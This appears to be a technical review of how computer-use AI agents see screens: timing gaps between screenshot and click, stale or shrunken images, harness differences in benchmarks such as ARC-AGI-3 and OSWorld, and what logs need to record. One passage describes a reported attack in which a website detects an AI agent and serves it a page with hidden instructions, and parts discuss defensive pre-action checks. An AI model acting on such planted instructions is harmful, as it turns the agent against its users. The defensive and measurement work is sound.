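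The success rates depend heavily on how strict the judge is. When the judge required an exact match, only 15.7 percent of the 70 attacks succeeded without the check, and 5.7 percent with it. ScaleGuard rejected none of the 70 harmless pictures, but with a sample that small, the true rejection rate could still be about 4 percent. It also examines ten versions of every picture, and the researchers did not measure the resulting delay, which could matter for an agent that has to act before the screen changes.

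## Experiments with screens that change while the agent thinks

An agent works from a screenshot while the program keeps running, so it doesn't see each change as it happens, as a person watching the screen would. By the time its click takes effect, the screenshot is usually several seconds old.

Ordinary web pages change enough in that time to cause errors. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the Forbes homepage. After the page loads, an advertisement appears and covers part of the area the agent means to click, and the click opens the advertisement. The agent chose the right place on the page it had been shown, but a person would have noticed the advertisement and avoided it.

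A screenshot can also be out of date when the model first receives it. Pillai, Nayak and Chen (2026) point out in *Desktop-Delta Bench* that the model's computation, the network, the application's rendering and the screen capture are not synchronized. An image captured just after a click may still show the page before the click took effect. It may also show an unrelated notification, which the model then mistakes for progress.

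### How long the gap lasts

The observation-to-action gap is the time between capturing a screenshot and the resulting action reaching the application. Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, measured it for Claude Opus 4.6 on ten tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday work on a real Ubuntu desktop. The gap averaged 6.51 seconds (standard deviation 3.59, range 3.18 to 13.23). Xu's measurement ended when the harness issued the mouse or keyboard event, so it excludes any delay before the application received the event.

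*Mind the Gap* (Qian, Qian and colleagues, 2026) timed five Android agents on three tasks each, with ten trials per task. The average gap for each agent on each task ranged from 4.18 to 15.43 seconds, though single gaps may have been shorter or longer. The choice of agent mattered most. Two agents averaged below 5.6 seconds on every task, while the other three never averaged less than 9.9.

An agent can spend much of the time between taking a screenshot and acting on it writing text. In *One Step, Four Clocks*, Chen and Wang (2026) profiled Agent S3 running a 27-billion-parameter model. It spent 51.9 percent of its response time writing checks, descriptions of the screenshot and plans, and another 16.2 percent on two separate model calls to locate the target. Asking an agent to think harder can therefore make its screenshot older by the time it acts.

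### Four events and four failures

Response time alone doesn't explain why an action failed. Chen and Wang divide each step into four events:

- Environment change: something relevant to the task changes on the screen.
- Observation: a screenshot becomes available to the software controlling the agent.
- Decision: the action becomes final.
- Action receipt: the application receives the click or keystroke.

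Suppose an agent bases a decision on a screenshot taken at 0 seconds and finalizes that decision at 5.0 seconds, and its click reaches the application at 5.3 seconds. The harness keeps capturing a new screenshot every second. The kind of failure then depends on when the screen changes.

| Failure | Change on the screen | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Missed | A warning appears at 2.2 s and vanishes at 2.8 s | No screenshot contains the warning |
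| Stale | The button moves at 2.5 s | The 3-second screenshot shows the new position, but the agent uses the old one |
| Invalidated | The button moves at 5.1 s | The click was right when the decision became final |
| Late | The button disappears at 4.0 s | The click arrives 1.3 s after the opportunity closed |

Each failure needs a different remedy. The harness has to keep observing while the model works so that it doesn't miss the warning. Extra screenshots help with a stale decision only if they arrive in time to change it. After the decision is final, only faster delivery can prevent the third failure. The fourth requires a faster response overall.

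Chen and Wang show why the distinction matters with two runs of a task in which the agent must click a notification before it disappears. In both runs, the click was received 400 milliseconds after the observation and failed. In the first, the notification disappeared after the agent decided to click but before the click was received. In the second, it disappeared before the agent decided, but the latest screenshot still showed it. Faster delivery might have prevented the first failure, while the second agent needed a more recent screenshot.

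The categories sometimes overlap. If a notification disappears after the agent sends a click but before the click arrives, the click is both invalidated and late. The diagnosis also depends on the harness, because an ordinary agent takes no screenshots while it thinks, so it has no newer evidence to ignore.

None of the four failures is evidence of poor perception by itself. The model in the table's third row had an accurate view of the screen until it made its decision. A stale decision counts against the model only if its input included the newer screenshot.

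### Paused, Replay and Live

To find out how much of an agent's failure rate comes from timing, Chen and Wang built ChronotopeGym, a set of five small tasks. The agent has to click a disappearing notification, click a moving balloon, type a code that may change, click a button that a banner may push down the page, or follow a trading signal that may reverse. Each task runs under three conditions:

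- In Paused, the task stands still while the agent thinks and acts.
- In Replay, the agent gets the same changing screenshots, at the same times, as in a live run, but an action that was right for the initial screen still succeeds.
- In Live, the task keeps changing, and the action must be right when the application receives it.

The difference between Paused and Replay isolates the effect of the changing images, which might confuse the model even if its answer stays valid. Replay and Live supply the same images on the same schedule, so a difference between them comes from the task changing before the action arrives.

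One agent, which used separate components to plan actions and locate targets, succeeded in 96 percent of Replay trials but only 29 percent of Live trials, so most of its Live failures came from the task continuing while it was thinking. Chen and Wang don't say which task these figures come from, so readers can't tell which of the four failures was responsible.

The results for Qwen3.8-27B are easier to interpret. On the notification task, it succeeded in every Paused and Replay trial and failed every Live trial. It identified the right target each time, but it took 5.3 seconds to respond and the notification disappeared after four seconds.

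On the balloon and trading tasks, success also fell from 100 percent to zero, even though the actions met the deadline. The balloon was moving at 8 pixels per second, so the click landed where the balloon had been. The trading signal had reversed after two seconds. Chen and Wang ran these tests only on agents that had already passed the Paused version, so a basic inability to do the task is an unlikely explanation.

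The time limit can largely determine a Live score. Agent S3 with a 27-billion-parameter model succeeded 88 percent of the time under a 16-second limit but never under an eight-second limit. A benchmark that used only one of those limits would not show how much the agent's success depends on the time allowed.

Many benchmarks leave the cause of such failures unclear. Chen and Wang list OSWorld and WebArena, a similar benchmark for websites, among those in which the program keeps running while the model computes. They report that none of the earlier benchmarks they compared tells the timing failures apart.

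### Updating the click without speeding up the model

A faster agent also acts on more recent screenshots, so any improvement in its success could be due to either the speed or the newer screenshots. Chen and Wang separated the two on the balloon task by keeping the model call, the decision time and the receipt time the same and changing only which screenshot supplied the click's coordinates. At 4, 8 and 16 pixels per second, clicks based on the first screenshot always missed, while clicks based on the latest one before the decision always hit.

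They also compared three ways of handling screen changes while the model is thinking. The agent can keep its original action, run the model again on a newer screenshot, or update only the click position or typed text. The table shows how many times Qwen3.8-27B succeeded out of 100 trials.

| Change on the screen | Keep | Run again | Update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balloon drifts at 2 pixels/s | 100 | 0 | 100 |
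| Balloon drifts at 4 pixels/s | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Balloon jumps 96 pixels once, at 2 s | 0 | 99 | 100 |
| Code changes once, at 2 s | 0 | 98 | 100 |
| Banner moves the button at 2 s | 0 | Not reported | 100 |
| Named balloon drifts among others at 8 pixels/s | 0 | 0 | 99 |

Running the model again worked when the screen changed once and then stayed still. It failed when the balloon kept drifting, because the second call added up to 6.1 seconds of delay, during which the balloon moved again. At 2 pixels per second, an agent that reliably succeeded with one call reliably failed with two. Allowing an agent a second call may therefore lower its score on a moving screen, even if the second screenshot is clear.

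The update took a median of 1.2 milliseconds, but it relied on code written for each task, such as code designed to follow a balloon. Fresh coordinates or text were enough to fix these errors, but the results don't show that an agent could find the right update on an unfamiliar page. With a smaller model, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, the same method raised the success rate on the balloon task from 0 to 69 percent.

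An update can't correct a wrong choice of action. When the trading signal changes from buy to sell, the agent has to decide again, because moving the click a few pixels doesn't help.

### Can models work out what changed?

If an agent takes another screenshot after acting, it still has to understand how that screenshot differs from the last one. Pillai and colleagues at NVIDIA tested this without a live screen. They recorded people doing office work in about 15 Linux applications and made 2,013 test items from the recordings.

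In 463 items, the model had to put three shuffled screenshots in chronological order. The screenshots were taken seconds or minutes apart, with other actions in between. In 105 of these items, one screenshot was a decoy from another recording, included to simulate a stale window or the wrong file. The model had to reject the decoy and order the other two, without knowing whether an item contained one. Random answers would be right 8.3 percent of the time.

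The best of the eight models, Gemini 3.6 Flash, answered 65.1 percent of the ordinary items and 65.7 percent of the decoy items correctly. More thinking made little difference to the models' scores. Pillai and colleagues allowed up to three retries per item and kept the best result, so an agent with only one attempt might do worse.

Spotting a decoy was easier than establishing an order. Claude Opus 4.8 identified 97.1 percent of the decoys but got only 51.4 percent of the items containing one fully right. That means it gave the correct order in 54 of the 102 items where it found the decoy, or 53 percent, compared with 50 percent by chance. Telling the models what task the person was doing raised decoy identification by 6.9 percentage points on average and lowered accuracy on the ordinary items by 2.2 points.

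Some models relied on the order in which they received the screenshots. For GLM-4.6V and MiniMax M3, between 37.7 and 45.6 percent of wrong answers repeated that order. An evaluator who always supplies screenshots from oldest to newest would mark such repetition correct and might conclude that the model understood the sequence.

The other 1,550 items showed the screen before and after one action, and the model had to identify the action. Pillai and colleagues report an F1 score for each type of action, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of actual cases the model found with the share of its labels that were right. The best scores were 0.96 for clicks, 0.95 for typed text, about 0.75 for drags, 0.70 for scrolling and 0.66 for keyboard commands. No model named the exact key combination more than 46.4 percent of the time.

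Resizing probably doesn't explain Claude's errors. The largest screens in the recordings were 1920 by 1080 pixels, and under Anthropic's published rules Claude Opus 4.8 would receive a screenshot of that size without resizing. Unlike in the timing failures above, the models had the relevant images but often failed to use them.

Human reviewers also had trouble with some of the before-and-after pairs. They rejected 43 percent of the original set, keeping only pairs in which the two images supported a single action. Even a careful judge may be unable to tell from two screenshots what happened between them, because an action such as saving a file may change one character in the title bar or nothing visible at all.

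### Checking again just before acting

An agent can reduce the risk by checking for changes immediately before it acts. Jiang et al. and Xu each built such a check. Both treat the gap between observation and action as a security problem, but a check that detects a deliberate change can also detect an advertisement that loads late.

The browser version by Jiang and colleagues monitors the page while the model thinks. It records added or removed elements, edited text, changed attributes and changes in size. Just before the click, the software checks this record. If it finds any changes, it cancels the click and alerts the user.

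Jiang and colleagues tested the check on an OpenAI sample agent, using nine pages they built and five real websites. They ran each case ten times and counted the case as a failure if the agent acted wrongly even once. The agent failed in all 14 cases without the check and in none with it. A warning in the prompt about changing pages made no measurable difference, presumably because the agent still got no new information before acting.

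The check added less than 0.05 seconds to each step. A gap of about 0.13 seconds remained between the check and the click, roughly 2 percent of the mean gap that Xu measured. The browser offers no way to freeze the page during this gap.

Xu's desktop version takes a new screenshot and compares it with the one the model used to choose its action. It checks a 160-by-160-pixel square around the intended click, then the rest of the screen, and finally the list of open windows. In tests with Claude Opus 4.6, it caught all 180 visible changes and added less than 0.1 seconds per action. Xu doesn't separately report the time that remains between the check and the click.

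| | Browser check | Desktop check |
|---|---|---|
| Tested on | 14 cases, ten runs each | 180 trials with visible changes |
| Result | Cases with wrong actions fell from 100 to 0 percent | Stopped all 180 actions |
| Added time | Under 0.05 s | Under 0.1 s |
| Remaining gap | About 0.13 s | Not reported |
| Main blind spot | Changes outside the page | Changes that leave no visible trace |

When a change left no visible trace, the desktop check stopped only one of 45 actions, and only because the browser happened to redraw part of the page. The interface state may therefore have changed even when the screenshots match. The browser check can detect some of these hidden changes, but it can't detect another program's window covering the browser.

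Blocking an action also doesn't complete the task. If a one-time code has expired, the check can prevent the agent from submitting it, but the agent still needs a new code and enough time to enter it. On a page that never stops changing, the check could block every click.

Neither paper establishes how often unnecessary stops would happen in normal use. Xu saw none in 30 ordinary trials, but with a sample that small the true rate could still be about 10 percent. The desktop check also stops an action if more than 0.2 percent of the screen's pixels change. On a 1920 by 1080 screen, that is an area about 64 pixels square, so a video playing in a corner would probably trigger it. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that advertisements that refresh can cause unnecessary pauses, but they don't measure how often.

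The way an agent specifies its target also matters. Of the ten browser agents that Jiang and colleagues tested, three resisted changes in layout. Those three selected page elements directly instead of clicking at screen coordinates, so their action still reached a button that had moved. All ten failed when a price changed or a code expired, because the button was still there but pressing it was no longer the right action.

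### What the recording shows the judge

A judge reviewing a screen recording naturally pauses it at the click, and so sees a later frame than the model did. With a gap of 6.51 seconds and a recording at 30 frames per second, the frame the model saw is about 195 frames earlier. An automated judge that takes frames from around the click makes the same mistake.

In one of Chen and Wang's examples, the screen shows the code 5858 when the agent observes it and 2860 by the time the agent types. The model reads the code in its screenshot correctly, and the agent enters 5858. Compared with the frame at the moment of typing, three of the four digits are wrong, so the entry looks like a gross reading error.

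The recording can also hide a real error. Suppose a model aims 40 pixels below a button, and a banner then pushes the button down by 40 pixels. The recording shows the click landing on the button, and the judge credits the model with locating a button it had missed.

Rewinding the recording by the average gap of 6.51 seconds could land on a frame well before or after the right one, because the gap varied from about 3 to 13 seconds in Xu's ten tasks. The judge needs the screenshot from the request that produced the click, and the harness can supply it only if its log links that screenshot to the click.

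## Case reports from benchmarks and deployed tools

A benchmark that compares models with people can mislead on every item if they receive the task in different forms. The cognitive scientist Chaz Firestone described the general problem in *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (2020). A system may fail a test because it lacks the ability (competence), or because something about the test prevents it from showing that ability (performance). A fair comparison therefore puts similar constraints on both sides. Firestone wrote mainly about image classifiers. Agents are also constrained by how much of a session the software lets the model keep.

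### The same game as a picture and as text

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games without instructions, so players must work out both the rules and the goal. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs it, says in its testing policy that it tries to use exactly the same procedure for people and AI, so that nobody benefits from extra information. People and AI receive much the same information, but in different forms.

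The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes each board as a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colors. People played using an app with buttons and a keyboard. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that each action in the official harness returns only a text version of the board and the current level.

| | Person | Model or agent |
|---|---|---|
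| Board | Colored picture | Text describing 4,096 cells |
| Moving up | Presses W or the up arrow | Names "ACTION1" |
| Choosing a cell | Clicks on it | Gives two coordinates from 0 to 63 |
| Available actions | Highlighted on the screen | Listed in the data that comes with the frame |

A transcript can easily lead a reader to think that a model received a colored picture when it received only numbers. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think on the previous version of its benchmark, the model's reasoning mentioned a green target and a magenta pattern, but the prompt contained only integers and didn't explain which color each one stood for. ARC Prize took the color references as a sign that the model's training had included ARC data.

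ARC Prize argues that neither the text format nor perception of the board limits frontier models. It cites a variant of one game on which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0 percent without a special harness and 97.1 percent with one built at Duke University. But the Duke harness lets the model run Python code to retrieve and transform earlier frames, so it also changes how the model can read the board. The result shows that the text contained enough information to play that game well, but it doesn't rule out that reading the board as plain text hurts the model's play. On another game, the same model scored zero with and without the harness.

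*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) takes the opposite view and attributes most failures on ARC-AGI-3 to misperception. It tested nine ways of presenting the opening frames of two games and scored the model's understanding out of 28. A list of coordinates that took 3,500 tokens per frame scored 3, and a short briefing that combined several descriptions scored 25. A format that labeled objects with their possible roles scored 20, but such labels supply some of what a player would otherwise have to work out. The differences between formats are large, but two opening frames are weak evidence about why models fail whole games.

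*Think Visually, Reason Textually* (2025) reports that on earlier ARC puzzles, simply drawing the grids as images lowered performance compared with text. Combining images and text seems to work well. In *VISTA* (2026), an agent that could look back at stored images and enlarge parts of them scored 94.10 on ARC-AGI-3. The score rose to 99.00 when the agent could also read the exact color values of chosen pixels, which a person looking at the board wouldn't have.

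Several other agents get both forms. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) describes one that receives each frame as text and as a PNG file, but doesn't test the two separately. The harness in Karten's *Continual Harness* also sends both. When an action produces an animation, it sends the first and last grids if they differ, and otherwise a selection of frames. A person sees the whole animation, so a question about what happened in the middle may be harder for the agent.

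### Two scores for one model

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two headline scores for the same model, 62.7 and 99.9 percent. The scores come from two harnesses that differ in what they pass on from earlier turns.

The Standard harness carries forward the notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which replaces a long history with a shorter version. ARC Prize describes the difference as context management and mentions no change in how the model receives the board. If the boards were text in both cases, Astra's near-perfect score suggests that receiving them as text is no longer much of an obstacle for the strongest models.

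The headline scores also come from different reasoning settings, "max" for the first and "high" for the second. The full results allow a comparison at equal effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard, percent | Provider Adapter, percent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 |

The gap is always at least 35.9 points. ARC Prize reports single runs rather than averages, so chance may explain the small differences within the right-hand column, but it can't plausibly explain the difference between the columns.

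OpenAI had found the same pattern two months earlier with GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness then discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. That limit holds at most 42 boards at one character per cell. A person needs about 50 actions to finish one level of the game vc33, so even a model that efficient would no longer have the start of the level in its context by the end. Retaining the reasoning and turning on compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. OpenAI was testing its own model and recommending its own API, but ARC Prize's later results with Astra support the finding.

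A person remembers what they were thinking one move ago, so by Firestone's standard the Provider Adapter arguably matches the human test more closely. But ARC Prize has a reasonable case for keeping the Standard harness, which gives every company's model the same interface, makes the model select what to write down, and lets an evaluator read those notes. With the Provider Adapter, ARC Prize can't see the reasoning that OpenAI's servers carry from one turn to the next, so part of the model's input is hidden in the highest-scoring runs.

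Comparing scores from different harnesses is an easy mistake to make. A widely repeated comparison put Astra at 99.9 percent and Sol at 7.8 percent, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra's score used the Provider Adapter and Sol's used the Standard harness. TNW had made the same comparison in its own launch coverage. With the Standard harness for both, Astra scores 62.7 percent and Sol 7.8 percent.

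### Screenshots the agent no longer has

Agents that work with images lose their history in similar ways. The Duck, an agent that won an ARC Prize milestone award, can view the board as an image, as text or in enlarged sections. It can play indefinitely because it continually removes its oldest messages. VISTA's agent stores old frames outside the context and can retrieve them. In one case, after the board reset, it retrieved four frames from the previous 22 turns in a single request and used them to reconstruct the map.

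Anthropic suggests replacing old screenshots with the text "[Image omitted]", but its sample code removes a different set of images from the one given in the accompanying description. With one new screenshot per turn and the default settings, pruning starts at the 29th screenshot. According to the description, the code then replaces the 25 oldest, which leaves numbers 26 to 29. The printed code leaves number 1 and numbers 27 to 29, because it selects the last 25 of the screenshots eligible for removal instead of the first 25.

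The first screenshot of a session may show an empty form that the agent has since filled in. An evaluator who relied on the description would assume that this image had been removed, but the model could still refer to it. The code also looks only for images placed directly in a message, so it would not remove screenshots inside tool results, where a harness usually puts them.

Compaction replaces most of the old screenshots with a text summary, and the agent continues with that summary and perhaps a few recent images. If the summary wrongly records that a box was ticked, the agent may no longer have the screenshot that would correct it. As with server-side clearing, the harness's own copy keeps the full history unless the developer shortens it to match.

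### OSWorld and the pages its agents reached

OSWorld, a desktop benchmark, lets the tester choose what the agent sees. In the original study, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested agents with a screenshot, an accessibility tree, both, or a screenshot with numbered marks on the controls. Some tasks ask for a colored background, but an accessibility tree normally doesn't include colors, so an agent given only the tree might fail such a task without making a visual error. A person doing the task sees the desktop itself, so OSWorld's human success rate of about 72 percent is a fairer reference for some of these set-ups than for others.

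An agent can also get a different page from the one a person would see at the same address. In 2025, the security researcher Shaked Zychlinski described how a malicious website could recognize an AI agent by its browser and network characteristics, then serve it a page containing hidden instructions while showing people a harmless one. An evaluator who opened the address in an ordinary browser to check the agent's work would see the harmless page.

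Websites can cause the same difference without malice. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) reports that Google search and some shopping sites blocked agents as robots or showed them a CAPTCHA, a test to tell people from programs. Other sites refused connections because of the agent's network address or location. The agent's screenshot of a block page is accurate, but the person who wrote the task had used a different page.

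XLANG Lab, which maintains OSWorld, found these problems while reviewing about 300 reports from AI companies and other users. A team of about ten people spent roughly two months on the repairs, even though the original authors had put more than 400 hours into checking the tasks before release. Besides blocked pages, they found several other ways in which the environment no longer matched the task:

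- Websites had changed since the authors wrote the tasks. The speed-test site speedtest.net, for example, no longer offered the file export that one task required.
- Some programs loaded too slowly. On new cloud machines, the office suite LibreOffice could take a minute to open for the first time.
- Missing fonts changed the layout of documents and slides.
- Some scoring programs rejected correct work, such as a spreadsheet formula that differed from the reference but gave the same result.

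Slow loading could spoil a task before the agent took its first screenshot. In one task, the agent has to insert a picture at the cursor. The set-up script presses the down key eight times to move the cursor to the ninth line, which works only if the document is already open. If it isn't, the cursor ends up somewhere else, and the agent may fail even if it inserts the picture exactly where its screenshot shows the cursor.

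XLANG Lab's team ensured that programs finished opening before the next step, adjusted waiting times, routed some traffic through proxies and replaced some websites. Where possible, they corrected the scoring without changing the task. OSWorld scores from before these repairs therefore come from a somewhat different test, and a failure in an old log may have been caused by the environment.

None of the repairs that XLANG Lab describes concerns a screenshot that failed to reach the model, but this doesn't show that every screenshot arrived. People outside the project reported many of the problems, and they could see a CAPTCHA or an unfair score in a recording but not that the model was missing an image. XLANG Lab also doesn't say how many of the 300 reports fell into each category, so we can't calculate from them what share of agents' failures came from the environment.

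### What judges see in Computer Agent Arena

In some evaluations, people judge the agent's work directly. In *Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), users set a task on a cloud computer, watched two anonymous agents attempt it, and chose the better one. This produced 2,201 usable votes on 12 agents.

At each step, an agent receives one 1280 by 720 pixel screenshot of the desktop. The user sets up the task on a live desktop streamed to their browser, then watches synchronized recordings of the two runs. The user may therefore mark an agent down for ignoring a message that appeared in the recording but not in any of the agent's screenshots.

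To give both agents the same starting conditions, Wang and colleagues ran them at the same time and recorded the machine image, software packages and set-up for each trial. These records are good evidence that the two agents started from matching computers, but they don't establish that the agents received equivalent input afterwards. Some models ran in their developers' own frameworks, which may handle screenshots and history differently from the standard agent used for the rest.

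To check the quality of the votes, the researchers had three people independently label each of 100 runs. Agreement was 0.72 for preference and 0.78 for correctness, where 1 is perfect, so the judgments were fairly consistent. But agreement can't rule out errors caused by the recording, because all three people would make the same ones.

The votes are still a sensible measure of what users think of an agent, since users also see the whole screen, but they are less useful for explaining why an agent failed. Wang and colleagues list imprecise clicks and memory lapses among the agents' common errors, and either could come from the model, from a detail lost at 1280 by 720 pixels, or from a screenshot the harness dropped.

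### Old screenshots of a changing page

Most of what we know about faults in deployed tools comes from users' posts and developers' notes. A forum report can show that a fault happens but not how often, because people post when something goes wrong and nobody counts the sessions in which the tool worked.

One of the most detailed posts, *`browser_take_screenshot` (cursor-ide-browser MCP) serves cached PNGs that disagree with `browser_snapshot`*, concerns the browser built into Cursor, a code editor with an AI agent. The browser has one tool that returns the page's text and structure and another that returns a screenshot. The post's author built a page that switched every three seconds between version A, a list of five fruits, and version B, which added a sixth. They then requested the page text and a screenshot eight times over about 12 minutes and computed a digest of each saved image.

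| Call | Time | Page text | Screenshot | Start of digest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11:13:31 | A (before navigation) | B | 768ab15 |
| 2 | 11:14:46 | A | A | 128af81 |
| 3 | 11:16:11 | A | A | 128af81 |
| 4 | 11:18:08 | A | A | 128af81 |
| 5 | 11:19:43 | A | A | 128af81 |
| 6 | 11:21:25 | B | A | 128af81 |
| 7 | 11:23:15 | A | B | 768ab15 |
| 8 | 11:25:08 | A | A | 128af81 |

Calls 2 to 6 returned identical files, as their matching digests showed, although the page had kept changing for more than six minutes. At call 6, the text was version B, but the screenshot still showed version A. The author concluded that the tool was returning a stored, outdated image.

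The digests are weaker evidence than they seem, because the test page has only two versions and a new screenshot of version A would normally have the same digest as an earlier one. The two mismatches could also be due to timing. If each screenshot came 0.9 seconds after the text, a page that switches every three seconds would change between the two about 30 percent of the time, or in about two of the seven valid pairs, which matches the table.

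Which explanation is likelier depends on how often the page changed. The author estimated about ten switches during calls 2 to 6, but a switch every three seconds would have produced about 130. If the browser had slowed the page down and ten is correct, a switch would rarely have fallen between the text and the screenshot, and a stored image would be the likelier explanation.

Cursor's staff confirmed the fault and said the fix would probably be to make the browser draw a fresh image before each capture. They advised users to rely on the page text until then and to treat the screenshot as a best effort. The digests would have been much stronger evidence if the page had displayed a constantly increasing number, since no two fresh screenshots taken at different times should then match.

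The author also noticed that the preview shown in the chat sometimes differed from the file on disk, so a digest of the saved file doesn't verify which image the model received. An agent that received an outdated image could describe it accurately and still tell the user that a repair had failed, or had worked, when the live page showed the opposite.

### Uploads that an app shrinks

In another thread on Cursor's forum, *The Chat is compressing image attachments*, a user asked why the AI kept working from a low-resolution copy of an attached picture. Staff replied that the app shrinks attached images to a maximum size before the model receives them. Users can't turn this off, and the interface doesn't clearly show that it happens. Saving the picture in the project folder and asking the agent to open it doesn't help, because the same limit applies.

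A second user reported that a full-page capture of 3,066 by 28,800 pixels reached the model at roughly 276 by 2,600, with text less than 3 pixels tall. The models that Vohra and Xu tested needed letters at least 4 pixels tall even in small images. The user was promoting a tool for the problem, but Cursor's staff accepted the explanation.

The measurement doesn't show which program shrank the image, because Anthropic's published limit for its high-resolution tier would by itself reduce such a capture to about 274 by 2,576 pixels, almost the measured size. The staff's reply is better evidence that the app shrinks it.

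Very tall captures lose the most detail because shrinking them to fit the height limit also shrinks their width. If the limit is 2,600 pixels on the longer side, a user could cut the capture into 12 pieces, each 2,400 pixels high. The app would then shrink each piece by only 15 percent, and the letters would be more than nine times as tall as in the single image. Users in the thread recommended slicing captures this way, with a small overlap so that no line of text gets cut in half.

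### Images that arrive as text

A tool can also return an image that the model receives as a long string of characters. *Visual perception lowering (AI SDK)*, a note by Grida's developers, explains how this happened in their AI agent. The agent opens pictures with a tool, and an adapter translates the result into the format each provider accepts.

In OpenAI's older Chat Completions format, which many other services copy, a tool's result can contain only text, so the adapter converted the image file into a text string. The model could not decode the string, so it guessed what the picture showed. Anthropic's format was unaffected because it accepts images in tool results, so the same agent could work with one provider and fail with another.

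A digest check on the image data might not catch this fault, because the text contains the complete file, and decoding it gives the original bytes and the same digest. The token count is more revealing. Grida gives about 1,500 tokens for an image delivered properly and about a million for one delivered as text. At four characters per token, a million tokens corresponds to a file of about 3 megabytes. Several large pictures could overflow the model's context, but a small icon might add only a few thousand tokens and go unnoticed.

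Grida's automated tests had missed the fault because they checked the image before the adapter changed it. The developers fixed the fault by moving each image out of the tool's result and into a user message right after that result. They also concluded that a reliable test has to send a picture through a real provider and ask about details the model couldn't guess.

### Menus outside the browser's screenshot

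Sometimes a screenshot is recent, sharp and properly delivered but omits the control the agent needs, such as a drop-down menu drawn by the operating system. Suppose the agent has to choose a country from such a menu. It clicks the field and the menu opens, but the next screenshot looks unchanged. The agent reasonably concludes that the click missed and clicks again, which may close the menu. A judge watching a recording of the whole desktop would see the menu open and close while the agent apparently ignored it, and would probably label this a perception error.

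Anthropic recommends that developers save full transcripts and draw the model's clicks on the screenshots it received. In this example, the drawing would show a well-placed click on a field with no menu beneath it. Anthropic also suggests using the keyboard, a script or the page's code to make the selection. If the agent then succeeds, it understood the task, but its success doesn't show that it can read the menu.

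## What a log has to record

A log has to record the images, text and settings of every request so that someone who didn't watch the run can reconstruct the model's input. Running the task again can't replace the log, because the page may have changed and the harness will capture new screenshots. A reader who has only the conversation, the score and a screen recording has to guess what the model received.

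### The fields for one step

The table lists what a harness should save at each step and a fault that each item could expose.

| Field | Fault it could expose |
|---|---|
| Captured image and its digest | The harness captured the wrong window, or captured it before the page had redrawn |
| Sent bytes and their digest | The harness sent a placeholder, an older image or a damaged copy |
| Width, height, format and detail setting | Shrinking removed the detail, or the harness converted clicks with the wrong dimensions |
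| Model requested and model that answered | A model with different image limits handled the request |
| Versions of the harness, its libraries and its tools | An update changed the resizing or the message order between two runs |
| Messages in order, with the digest of every image | The harness had already removed the screenshot that the model needed |
| Accessibility tree or page code, as sent | The text contradicted the screen or stopped before the relevant control |
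| Times of capture, request, response and action | The screen changed after the capture |
| Action as returned and as executed | The model chose the right place, but the harness clicked elsewhere |
| Reported input tokens | The image was missing or arrived as text |

The harness should compute the second digest from the request itself, just before sending it. If it computes the digest from a resized file on disk and then sends another file by mistake, the log will still look correct. A digest of the decoded pixels is also worth saving, because it can show that a change in the file's digest is harmless.

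The logged dimensions should include the display size the harness declares to the model. Anthropic's computer tool takes a width and height in its settings, and Anthropic lists a mismatch between those values and the actual image size among the causes of clicks that always miss in the same direction. The log needs both sizes because a reader can't detect a mismatch from one alone.

A detail setting of "auto" is hard to interpret without the model's name and the date, because OpenAI's published rules vary with both. The safest record includes a copy of the provider's rules from the day of the run.

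The model name in a request can also mislead, because two runs with the same name may have used different models. UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026), the release notes for the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation framework Inspect, mentions two retired DeepSeek model names that now refer to a newer model.

The order of text and images within a message affects the result. Anthropic recommends putting the instruction before the screenshot, which it says improves click accuracy. Until version 0.3.278, released on 9 October 2026, some of Inspect's standard prompt functions moved the text after the images, even if the evaluator had written it first. UK AISI warns that scores may shift when evaluators rerun the affected tests. The images and wording are the same in both versions, so a reader could explain the shift only if the log recorded the message order or the Inspect version.

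For an accessibility tree, the harness should save the text it sent, including any note that the text was cut off. It can also record the live state of an important control when it captures the tree. If the page's script shows a checkbox as ticked and the tree shows it as empty, the tree is wrong.

All timestamps should come from one clock. If the clock on the agent's virtual machine is two seconds ahead of the harness's clock, the log may show a screen change as happening after a capture that was actually taken later.

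The action the harness carries out may not be the one the model requested. Until version 0.3.284, if a model requested a click outside the screen, Inspect's computer tool clicked at the screen's edge instead. It now rejects such clicks. If a log from an older version recorded only the requested position, a reader would not know that the tool had clicked whatever was at the edge.

### One step with three different pictures

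Suppose an agent has to tick the box on a form and then press Submit. It ticks the box at step 11 but clicks it again at step 12, which clears it. The agent's display is 1920 by 1080 pixels, and the harness shrinks every screenshot to 1280 by 720. The log and the screen recording would contain the following, with each digest cut to four characters.

| | Recording, just before the click | Captured image | Sent image |
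|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 14:03:12.1 | 14:03:06.0 | 14:03:06.3 |
| Dimensions | 1920 × 1080 | 1920 × 1080 | 1280 × 720 |
| Checkbox | Ticked | Ticked | Empty |
| "Saved" message | Visible | Absent | Absent |
| Digest at step 12 | None | 7c1e | 40b9 |
| Digest at step 11 | None | e265 | 40b9 |

The message is in the recording but not in the captured image because it first appears at 14:03:09.4, which is 3.4 seconds after the capture. The model therefore could not have received it.

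The harness sent the same bytes at both steps, even though the two captures have different digests. This explains why the tick is missing from the sent image better than shrinking does, because a 16-pixel checkbox would still be 10.7 pixels wide after the harness shrank the screenshot.

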